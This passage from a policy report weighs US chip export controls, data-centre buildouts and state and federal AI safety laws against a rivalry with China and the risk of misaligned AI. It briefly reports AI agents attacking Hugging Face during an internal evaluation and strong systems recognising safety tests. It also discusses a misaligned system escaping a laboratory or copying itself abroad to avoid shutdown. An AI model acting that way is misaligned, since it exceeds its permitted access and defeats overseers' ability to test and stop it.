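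### Tying the controls to an offer

Export controls could still help if misalignment is the main threat, provided the United States were willing to trade them for limits on dangerous AI development. Triolo quotes a version of this idea in which democracies isolate their adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", but he rejects it because he thinks it misjudges how great powers behave. Any Chinese leader would find it hard to accept a deal that left China permanently behind. If the deal instead let China catch up, the United States would give up more the larger its lead, so very effective controls could make Washington less willing to sign. Soviet and American leaders agreed to their first limits on strategic arms only after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up.

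A trade would work only if China wanted what Washington was holding back. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing values older chips less than independence in chipmaking. It would probably place a higher value on the newest chips and the tools to make them, but those are what the United States would least like to hand over. The tools would be especially awkward to trade, because Washington could not withdraw the benefit once China had used them to build its own industry.

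Washington would also have to be able to lift the controls if it promised to do so in an agreement. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and would make it harder for a president to loosen them. Beijing could then be more confident that the controls would last if it refused an agreement, but less confident that a president could lift them if it accepted one.

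So far the United States has not used relief in this way. It let Nvidia sell the H200 on conditions about American supply, customer checks, testing and tariffs, none of which concerned how carefully Chinese companies developed AI. CNA reported that Trump has also suggested China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If China can get relief by waiting, it has no reason to offer anything for it.

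The game described by Abraham and colleagues shows why the condition matters. With the lower of the two invented costs of haste, each country gets 6 if both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone gets 7. Suppose the United States withheld chips only if China accelerated, and that this lowered China's payoff by 1.5. China would then get 5.5 for accelerating alone, so it would do better to be careful as long as it expected the United States to be careful too. If the United States withheld chips whatever China did, China would get 4.5 for being careful and 5.5 for accelerating alone. It would be worse off than without the controls and would still gain 1 by accelerating alone.

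The same is true of the United States, which would still get a payoff of 7 by racing alone. An agreement would therefore also need to penalize the United States for racing. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended at the time of the November summit, could serve as that penalty. Each government could make its own restriction depend on how fast the other was developing AI, if it had a reliable way to find out.

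## National buildouts of computing power and energy

The United States uses export controls to slow China's AI development and is expanding data centres and power supply to speed up its own. Both can lengthen the American lead, but the buildout also leaves less time to prepare for dangerous AI systems. How much less time, and whether the extra computing power brings any benefit in return, depends on how companies use it and on the terms under which they get land, money and electricity.

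### What companies and governments are building

Private companies do most of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of which goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same 2026 figures for Amazon ($220 billion) and Microsoft ($170 billion).

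The federal government mainly makes it easier for others to build. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), that covers data centres needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. It requires agencies to shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land, including land on military bases, and look for loans, grants and tax breaks for these projects. Federal aid does not normally trigger an environmental review if it covers less than half of a project's cost.

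OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but it is a private venture. Its backers planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

The Genesis Mission is closer to a state programme. Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" that will combine federal scientific data with supercomputers and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the programme had 297 projects after its first year.

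Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and the like, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The total is about 1 per cent of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

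According to CNAS, the United Arab Emirates and the United States agreed in May 2025 on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and on imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia's deal with the United States included over $80 billion of AI investment between the two countries. In 2022 China began a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move data centres to its western provinces, where land and energy are cheaper.

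Supporters often present the energy part of a buildout as sensible whatever happens with AI. *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), from a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends building every kind of power generation, modernising the grid and reforming permits. The commission intends these recommendations to last from one administration to the next. Its members included executives from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, who all stand to gain from a buildout.

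The argument for building more energy infrastructure has some merit, since homes and factories can use the power lines if AI disappoints. But if a shortage of electricity is holding AI development back, adding more will speed it up. Expanding the power supply, which looks like the safest measure economically, could therefore have the largest effect on the pace of AI development.

### How much time a faster buildout costs

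An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 25 times as much compute as today's largest training run. The time until someone can train such a system is

time in years = log(25) / log(yearly growth in training compute)

If training compute grows fivefold each year, the 25-fold increase needed for the capability takes 2 years. With tenfold growth, it takes about 1.4 years. In the last column of the table, better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, as in the earlier calculation of China's delay.

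| Yearly growth in training compute | Time to the capability | Time if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 24 months | 14.6 months |
| 6 times | 21.6 months | 13.6 months |
| 10 times | 16.8 months | 11.6 months |

Raising growth from 5x to 10x a year therefore removes about seven months of preparation, or about three if methods also improve. The loss is smaller with better methods because the capability arrives sooner anyway, leaving faster growth less time to add up.

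These figures depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Nobody knows whether the multiple is 25 or 2,500, or whether compute alone would be enough. Extra chips will bring the date forward by less if developers run short of good data or ideas, or if companies use most of the new chips to serve customers. Better methods could also arrive sooner than assumed in the table, because developers with more chips can run more experiments.

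Training compute probably can't grow 10 times a year for long. Spending by the four companies rose to 1.84 times its previous level in a year. To get 5 times the training compute from that increase, a developer would need about 2.7 times as much compute per dollar, either from cheaper chips or by using a larger share of its chips for its biggest run. To get 10 times the compute, it would need 5.4 times as much per dollar. Government policy presumably does much less than double the growth rate. If faster permits and the use of federal land raised growth from 5 to 6 times a year, they would remove between one and two and a half months.

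In the rivalry future, the purpose of the buildout is to gain these seven months, which would add to the American lead if China's pace stayed the same. The United States could in principle use them for safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed, but only if all the American companies that the buildout had sped up held back together.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Extra chips also let AI agents do more research. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes an early example from the Genesis Mission at the laboratory, which is in Tennessee. Researchers there connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and improves variations of computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, said some optimisation tasks that could have taken months or even years now took something like days.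 Making software run faster on the same machine has much the same effect as adding chips.

CNAS expects these advantages to compound, so that a country with the most compute becomes ever harder to catch. This is the best argument for a buildout if China is the main danger. But if the main danger is misaligned AI, the same cycle could be the start of an intelligence explosion, and the buildout would supply the computing power and energy for it.

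Oak Ridge's work also shows why such a cycle might run more slowly than the hardware allows. The researchers had to choose AlphaEvolve's goals carefully and reward it for correct results, and experts still had to review its code before anyone used it. More chips do not speed up that expert review. A laboratory in a hurry could skip the review, but it would then have more code in its systems that no person had checked.

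### Sunk capital

Once a company has paid for a data centre, it has a strong reason to keep it busy. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald, and to another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. About 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years. If all the equipment it bought that quarter stood idle for a year, Google would lose roughly $5 billion of the equipment's useful life.

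Debt adds to the pressure. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). A government that lends to such projects, or guarantees their loans, takes on some of the same financial interest in their success. In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, German, Dutch and French officials found it hard to act against a developer that the state had funded.

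Companies are under pressure to earn money from their chips, but a company could fill its data centres with paying customers and still postpone its next large training run. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 despite its spending commitments. Investors can also slow a buildout for their own reasons. Chittum notes that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Even so, a company short of cash is more likely to rush its products to market than to take chips out of service as a precaution.

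### Whether a national programme invites a matching one

A public programme may prompt a rival to start its own, and American officials have described theirs in terms that would encourage this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) presented the mission as a way "to win and stay ahead in the AI race". The Energy Department now says the mission's awards advance "Super Intelligence for Science", though the projects include work on water resources and fission reactors. A Chinese official who took that name literally would greatly overestimate the threat the programme poses.

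However, the dates do not show that American programmes caused Chinese ones. "Eastern Data, Western Computing" began three years before Stargate, and China had raised $48 billion for its state chip fund by May 2024. Joe Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure described competitors as "already" racing to take the lead. Each government can cite the other's programme to justify its own.

Beijing can also see the private spending, whatever Washington announces, and that spending is about a hundred times larger than Genesis. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's latest results, where executives talked mostly about demand for cloud services. Cancelling Genesis would therefore do little to reassure China. Washington could drop the language of a race without giving up any compute.

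### Computing power for safety work

Safety researchers also need chips to test large models, study how the models work inside, and train AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A larger supply could let them do more of this, and could help defenders find software weaknesses before attackers do.

Whether a buildout makes the world safer depends on how companies divide the new compute, which they seldom publish. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on aligning superintelligence. The company disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

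Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the promise covered a fixed stock. If the company's compute had grown fivefold each year, 20 per cent of the 2023 stock would have been less than 1 per cent of the total two years later. A promise of a share of all future compute would not shrink in this way.

Governments spend little on safety work by comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research in 2025 with about £15 million. Trump's order on Genesis contains detailed requirements on cybersecurity, classified information and user vetting, but none on whether the AI agents reliably do what people intend.

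If a company gives safety a fixed share of its compute, and progress on both safety and capabilities depends only on compute, a faster buildout would speed up both without changing which came first. A faster buildout does harm to the extent that safety depends on things that more chips cannot speed up, such as new laws or experience of how systems fail in use. It helps if safety researchers are short of chips and get a larger share of the new ones. Leike's complaint suggests that they have been short at least once, but they did not get a larger share then.

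### Data centres within reach of American law

Another argument for building at home is that companies will otherwise build abroad. CNAS warns that undemocratic countries with money, spare energy and flexible rules want data centres large enough for the most advanced training, and that they could overtake the United States. An American court can order inspectors into a data centre in Texas but not into one in Abu Dhabi, and in an emergency officials could send engineers to cut power to the Texas site.

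The government has this advantage only if it knows which models run in which building, has the legal authority to stop them and has practised doing so. Trump's order on data centres doesn't require agencies to inspect what companies run in them, and it doesn't give anyone the power to switch them off. The players of Robot Insurgency lacked this power. A shutdown would do little against a system that had already copied itself to another country.

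Building data centres in the United States helps against misaligned AI only under certain conditions. The advantage is more straightforward in a rivalry with China, because data centres on American soil are harder for a rival to seize or for a foreign host country to withhold in a dispute.

### The overhang argument

Some people argue that restraint would be more dangerous than speed because unused computing power would build up, and AI capabilities could jump suddenly once developers used it for training. This unused computing power is called an overhang. Sam Altman made the argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI essay, where he preferred an early start and gradual progress partly because they would leave less of an overhang.

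Under the table's assumptions, if developers stopped training larger models for a year while chip production continued, the compute available for training could still grow fivefold. Better methods would also make each chip about 2.8 times as effective. Because of this overhang, the first model after the pause could be trained with about 14 times the effective compute of the last one before it. The pause would not make any capability arrive earlier than it would have otherwise. The danger is that developers would go straight to a much stronger system without trying the ones in between, whose failures might have warned them.

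The risk of a sudden jump in computing power after a pause in training is a good reason to be careful about pauses, but a poor argument for a faster buildout. If companies increased their chips tenfold a year instead of fivefold, a one-year pause would allow the equivalent of a 28-fold jump when training resumed. If they also stopped adding chips, better methods would still allow a 2.8-fold jump, or less if those methods also depend on large experiments. So a country that expects to want a pause should prefer to have fewer idle chips when it begins.

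Supporters can reply that American restraint would not stop China or the Gulf states from accumulating chips, and that the jump might then happen there. That is true, so the case for restraint depends on how much others would build. An agreement limiting new data centres on both sides would avoid this problem if each side could verify the other's compliance.

### The Texas freeze

In August 2026 Texas paused part of its buildout for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres applying to join the state's grid. The same day ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving new data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits. Permitting had resumed by 16 November, but as of 28 November no public information showed that the grid freeze had ended, according to the National Law Review's *Texas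 Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

The Texas governor halted data center permitting out of concern for the reliability and security of the grid, household electricity bills and local water supplies, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Developers had to disclose their expected power and water use, their tax breaks and who owned each project, among other things, as FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reported, but none of these disclosures concerned what the computers would do.

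The freeze shows that a government can stop new data centres quickly when it controls the electricity. It is weaker evidence that such a freeze would slow AI. ERCOT's queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, and the chair of the state's utility commission had already said that much of that demand would never materialize. In October the four companies' spending plans for the year were almost unchanged. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because, it said, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

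Such a freeze would also be a poorly targeted safety measure. It would delay a hospital's data centre as much as one for training the strongest models, and it would not restrict training in existing data centres. If companies kept buying chips while they waited for power, the freeze would add to the overhang.

### Conditions on public support

A buildout is quite different if companies must accept conditions in return for public help. Under Biden's order, the Defense and Energy Departments would each have looked for at least three federal sites to lease for the largest data centres. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) lists the order's principles, including better security at AI laboratories, further work to evaluate the risks of future systems, and clean power. The American Public Power Association explained that developers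 on federal sites would have taken on contractual obligations.

Biden also supported building quickly. In the *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he listed AI safety among his aims and vowed not to let America be "out-built". Trump revoked the executive order six months later. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House criticized the order's "DEI and climate requirements", but the revocation also removed its aims on security and risk.

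Conditions work only on companies that want what the government offers. Firms that can spend over $700 billion a year hardly need federal loans, but many of them need electricity. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Power, land and permits give governments more leverage than money does. Texas already uses some of this leverage. A draft contract for large users of its grid would let officials audit them, and would let the grid operator, ERCOT, give part of their transmission capacity to others in certain circumstances. Senate Bill 6, the state law behind the contract, also requires equipment that lets utilities cut off new large users in a grid emergency.

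A similar contract could require a data centre to shut down if officials declared an AI emergency, and to rehearse this every year. The requirement would do little harm if China were the main threat, although Chinese hackers would certainly look for ways to trigger a shutdown. It would help against misaligned AI if officials noticed the danger before the system had spread. A grid operator can't cut off a data centre that runs on its own gas turbines, and Trump's order helps companies to build such on-site power plants. To be sure of a shutdown, the government would have to make the site itself responsible for it.

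Another condition could reserve part of the compute for outside safety researchers. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a developer that gave up a tenth of its compute would reach any given capability about 24 days later, and one that gave up a fifth would reach it about seven weeks later. Unless the race were extremely close, this delay would do little harm to the American lead, and the research might help a lot if misaligned AI is the main threat. The benefit would be smaller if safety research lacks good ideas and skilled people more than it lacks chips.

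The condition with the greatest effect would let a company use publicly supported sites for a larger training run only after its current systems pass safety tests, as in the earlier example of a conditional build. If a system failed, this rule would delay American companies by more than a few weeks. It would also depend on tests that the strongest systems can sometimes recognise as tests. Companies could avoid the rule by training on private sites, so it would need to apply to grid connections as well as federal land.

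The legal form of a condition affects how easily a later government can drop it. Trump could cancel Biden's order with a single sentence. A condition in a signed lease or connection contract would be harder to drop because the company would have to agree, though a company that disliked the condition would gladly agree.

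## Removing safety rules in the name of competitiveness

Governments can attach safety conditions to land and electricity, but since January 2025 the US government has mostly tried to remove rules on AI, including state rules. The case for removal rests on four claims: safety rules slow developers down, the American lead is short, Chinese developers aren't slowed as much, and whoever gets ahead gains a great deal. If any of these claims is false, a safety rule may be worth keeping even for someone who cares only about staying ahead of China.

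Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A month later OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win, and quotes both statements as examples of it.

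### From the Action Plan to December 2026

A 2023 order by Joe Biden required AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) later called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The revocation left few federal safety rules for developers, so debate over such rules moved to the states.

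The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out federal money. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) lists the three accompanying orders, which cover data centres, exports of American AI and the political neutrality of models that agencies buy. The plan also supported some safety work, calling for research on how to interpret and control AI systems.

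The House had already tried something stronger in May 2025, when it passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that by November Republicans were again trying to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law.

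In December 2025 Trump turned to executive power. Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the Commission has no power to preempt state law.

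Federal pressure had some effect before any court ruled. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026 after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the privacy group said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

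As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law overriding state AI rules. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee the day it was introduced in July. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor the head of the privacy group expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

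### What the state laws require

Three states have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
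| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |

In October 2026, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. IAPP's *A Bipartisan Blockbuster Bill on AI* describes the three states' frameworks as very similar apart from the Illinois audits.

The California and New York laws rely on disclosure and don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. A company can be held to its published safety plan, and officials who hear of an incident can warn others. That would help if misaligned AI is the main danger, provided its early failures are visible. California's law is also useful in a rivalry with China because it requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

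### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative is a voluntary agreement. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported. On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out its four layers:

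- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of the team and the auditor

On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

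In one respect, the Accord deals with misaligned AI better than California's law does, because it commits companies to control their models during training. Models can do harm before customers use them, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. But the reports go to the board, and no regulator can fine a company that stops complying. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The Accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

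Companies are also most likely to abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor is close, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A shared accord might hold better because each signatory knows the others have made the same promise, but only if they can see whether the others are keeping it. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies would avoid that risk if a law required the same controls.

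### What safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten tries to quantify the claim that safety rules slow AI development. He estimates that METR has a budget of about $5 million a year and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, about $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself, and expects OpenAI's next major training run to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 per cent. He thinks the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 per cent.

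Alexander compares this with an American advantage of about ten to one in total computing power, which he thinks is worth one to two years. Suppose that a developer pays for compliance by training a smaller model, and that training compute grows fivefold a year. The delay is the time that growth takes to make up the difference:

delay in days = 365 × log(1 + added cost) / log(5)

| Added to training cost | American advantage, starting from 10 to 1 | Delay |
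|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 to 1 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 2 days |
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 4 to 5 days |
| 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 5 months |

Alexander concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. The last row shows the delay if both are true. Whether the American lead is long enough to absorb that delay depends on how one measures the lead. By the same formula, a tenfold compute advantage is worth about 17 months, but Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of only four to seven months on cyber tasks. A two-day delay is under 2 per cent of even that gap, but a five-month delay could use up all of it.

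The 1 per cent figure comes from informal conversations, so it is a rough guide at best. It also applies only to rules that require paperwork and testing, as the three state laws do, and not to rules that stop a company from training or releasing a model. A conditional build, in which training waits for safety tests, could delay a company by months.

Other policies affect the American lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American compute advantage to about two to one. A fall from ten to one to that level would lose the United States a year of growth, roughly 160 times the delay from a 1 per cent rule. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules cite competition with China but also support selling it chips.

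The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, produced a very different estimate. In November 2025 it calculated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If federal taxes are about 17 per cent of national output, this would imply that state laws reduce output by about 1 per cent. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

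The two estimates cover different laws, so they do not contradict each other. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. Most have nothing to do with training powerful models. Alexander makes a similar complaint about Colorado's original act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI tools for discrimination every year and to let people appeal decisions that affected them. He thinks such rules could do real damage in a rivalry, because he expects China to compete mainly by putting AI to use faster.

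The most burdensome rules are generally not the ones that guard against misaligned AI. Repealing a badly drafted law on hiring software might speed up adoption and leave the danger of losing control roughly unchanged. Repealing the frontier laws would save a few large companies a few days, but the public would lose its view of their safety work. Blanket preemption would remove both kinds of law, and its supporters can use the burden of the first kind to argue against the second.

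### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that deregulation fails even as a national security policy. He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed leads to a lasting advantage, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. If every country acts on these assumptions, none keeps its gain, and the dangers accumulate.

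Suppose safety rules add 1 per cent to training costs in both the United States and China. If both countries repeal them, the ratio of their computing power stays the same, and both reach a dangerous capability two days sooner, with fewer precautions. If only the United States repeals them, it gains two days on China. On Alexander's figures, the gain is so small that it hardly matters whether China repeals its rules too.

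On the first assumption, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These figures compare scores and do not show how many months apart the developers were, but they suggest that rivals catch up quickly. Alexander also supports keeping safety rules, but for the opposite reason. He thinks the American lead is large enough to survive them, while Abiri thinks it is too brief to justify removing them. Someone who thinks the lead is small but decisive can reject both arguments if the rules would delay American developers by months rather than days.

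Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He claims that clear rules often speed up innovation, and says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the Chinese carmaker. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is some reason to doubt that safety rules are ruinous. But car buyers wanted what the new standards encouraged, and it is less clear that customers will pay for protection against a loss of control over AI.

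His third argument is the strongest if misaligned AI is the main danger. He warns that deregulation removes the tools for keeping a very capable system under human control. But the symmetry in his title does not hold here. A system that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten everyone, including Americans, so American safety rules have value even if China has none. A country that dropped its precautions because a rival had would add the risk from its own systems to the risk from its rival's.

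### China's own rules

Deregulation is "mutual" only if China also deregulates, and on the whole it has not. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, and their systems must uphold "core socialist values". American chatbot companies face no such assessment before release. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

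China has weakened or set aside some planned AI rules for the sake of speed. A draft of its 2023 generative AI measures would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version only asked companies to take steps towards that, and it exempted research and development not offered to the public. China's State Council included a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office, so it is poor evidence that American deregulation leads China to loosen its rules.

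The exemption for research matters most for misalignment. China's binding rules mainly govern what AI tells the public and have little to do with how a laboratory controls a powerful system it has not released. An official AI safety framework mentions the danger of losing control of AI, but it is not binding. The American claim that China develops AI unburdened by rules is therefore wrong about consumer products but closer to the truth about the most advanced research.

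Alexander suggests that American safety rules might strengthen Chinese officials who want such rules too, since China is having a similar debate about whether caution would make it fall behind. This is plausible but hard to test. At least American rules would give those officials an answer to anyone who said only China was slowing itself down.

### Conflicting rules and one national standard

Critics of state regulation have a good point that conflicting rules waste companies' time without making anyone safer. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small firms will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

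The frontier laws conflict much less. A developer can satisfy both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one, and it can publish largely the same safety framework in each state. Even if each of the three laws slowed a developer by a separate 1 per cent, the total delay would be about a week. If all fifty states passed such laws and no work for one counted towards another, the delay would be about three months, which is serious when the US lead over China may be four months. That case is extreme, but it is a fair reason to want one standard before many more states act.

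The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal for one. The version introduced in July covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
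| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Give a licensed outside verifier access to records at any time |

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. Together, the two orders could stop a developer for about four and a half months, or longer if the Secretary renewed the final one. This power is the only part of the bill that could make the United States lose its lead, and it would apply only when officials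 had found a danger that could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States ahead. Much of it would serve both aims. Rules on the security of model weights make it harder for China to steal them and for a misaligned system to escape, and one set of audits costs less than several.

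The bill's details could still make it better suited to one future than the other. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an official who feared China might count a longer lead among the benefits. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity, so the bill would do little about the armed forces' own use of AI. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody died and the answer would depend on what the government counts as "loss of control". Trahan's rewrite would reportedly widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

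The sharpest dispute is over what the states may do. The July version would bar them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, a ceiling aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's rewrite would make the federal law a floor that overrides only weaker state laws. A floor would give industry less uniformity, although states would have little reason to exceed a strong federal standard. Under a ceiling, only Congress could correct a federal standard that turned out to be weak.

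An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed a three-year preemption as a compromise. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could override all three frontier laws, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of such a freeze. At the present rate of growth, developers would be training with 125 times as much compute after three years.

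Timing could matter as much as the choice between a floor and a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and federal agencies often miss such deadlines. If Congress chooses a ceiling, it could delay the bar on state rules until the federal requirements are in force, so that a slow agency would not leave developers with no rules.

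## Cold War security measures that raised the risk of nuclear accident and escalation

The disputes over chips, data centres and safety rules are mostly about harm that nobody has yet seen, but nuclear weapons have a longer record. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each took measures to stop the other from disarming it in a surprise attack. Several of these measures endangered both countries by making an accidental explosion or a mistaken war more likely. Much of the evidence comes from declassified records and two books, Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013).

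### Always and never

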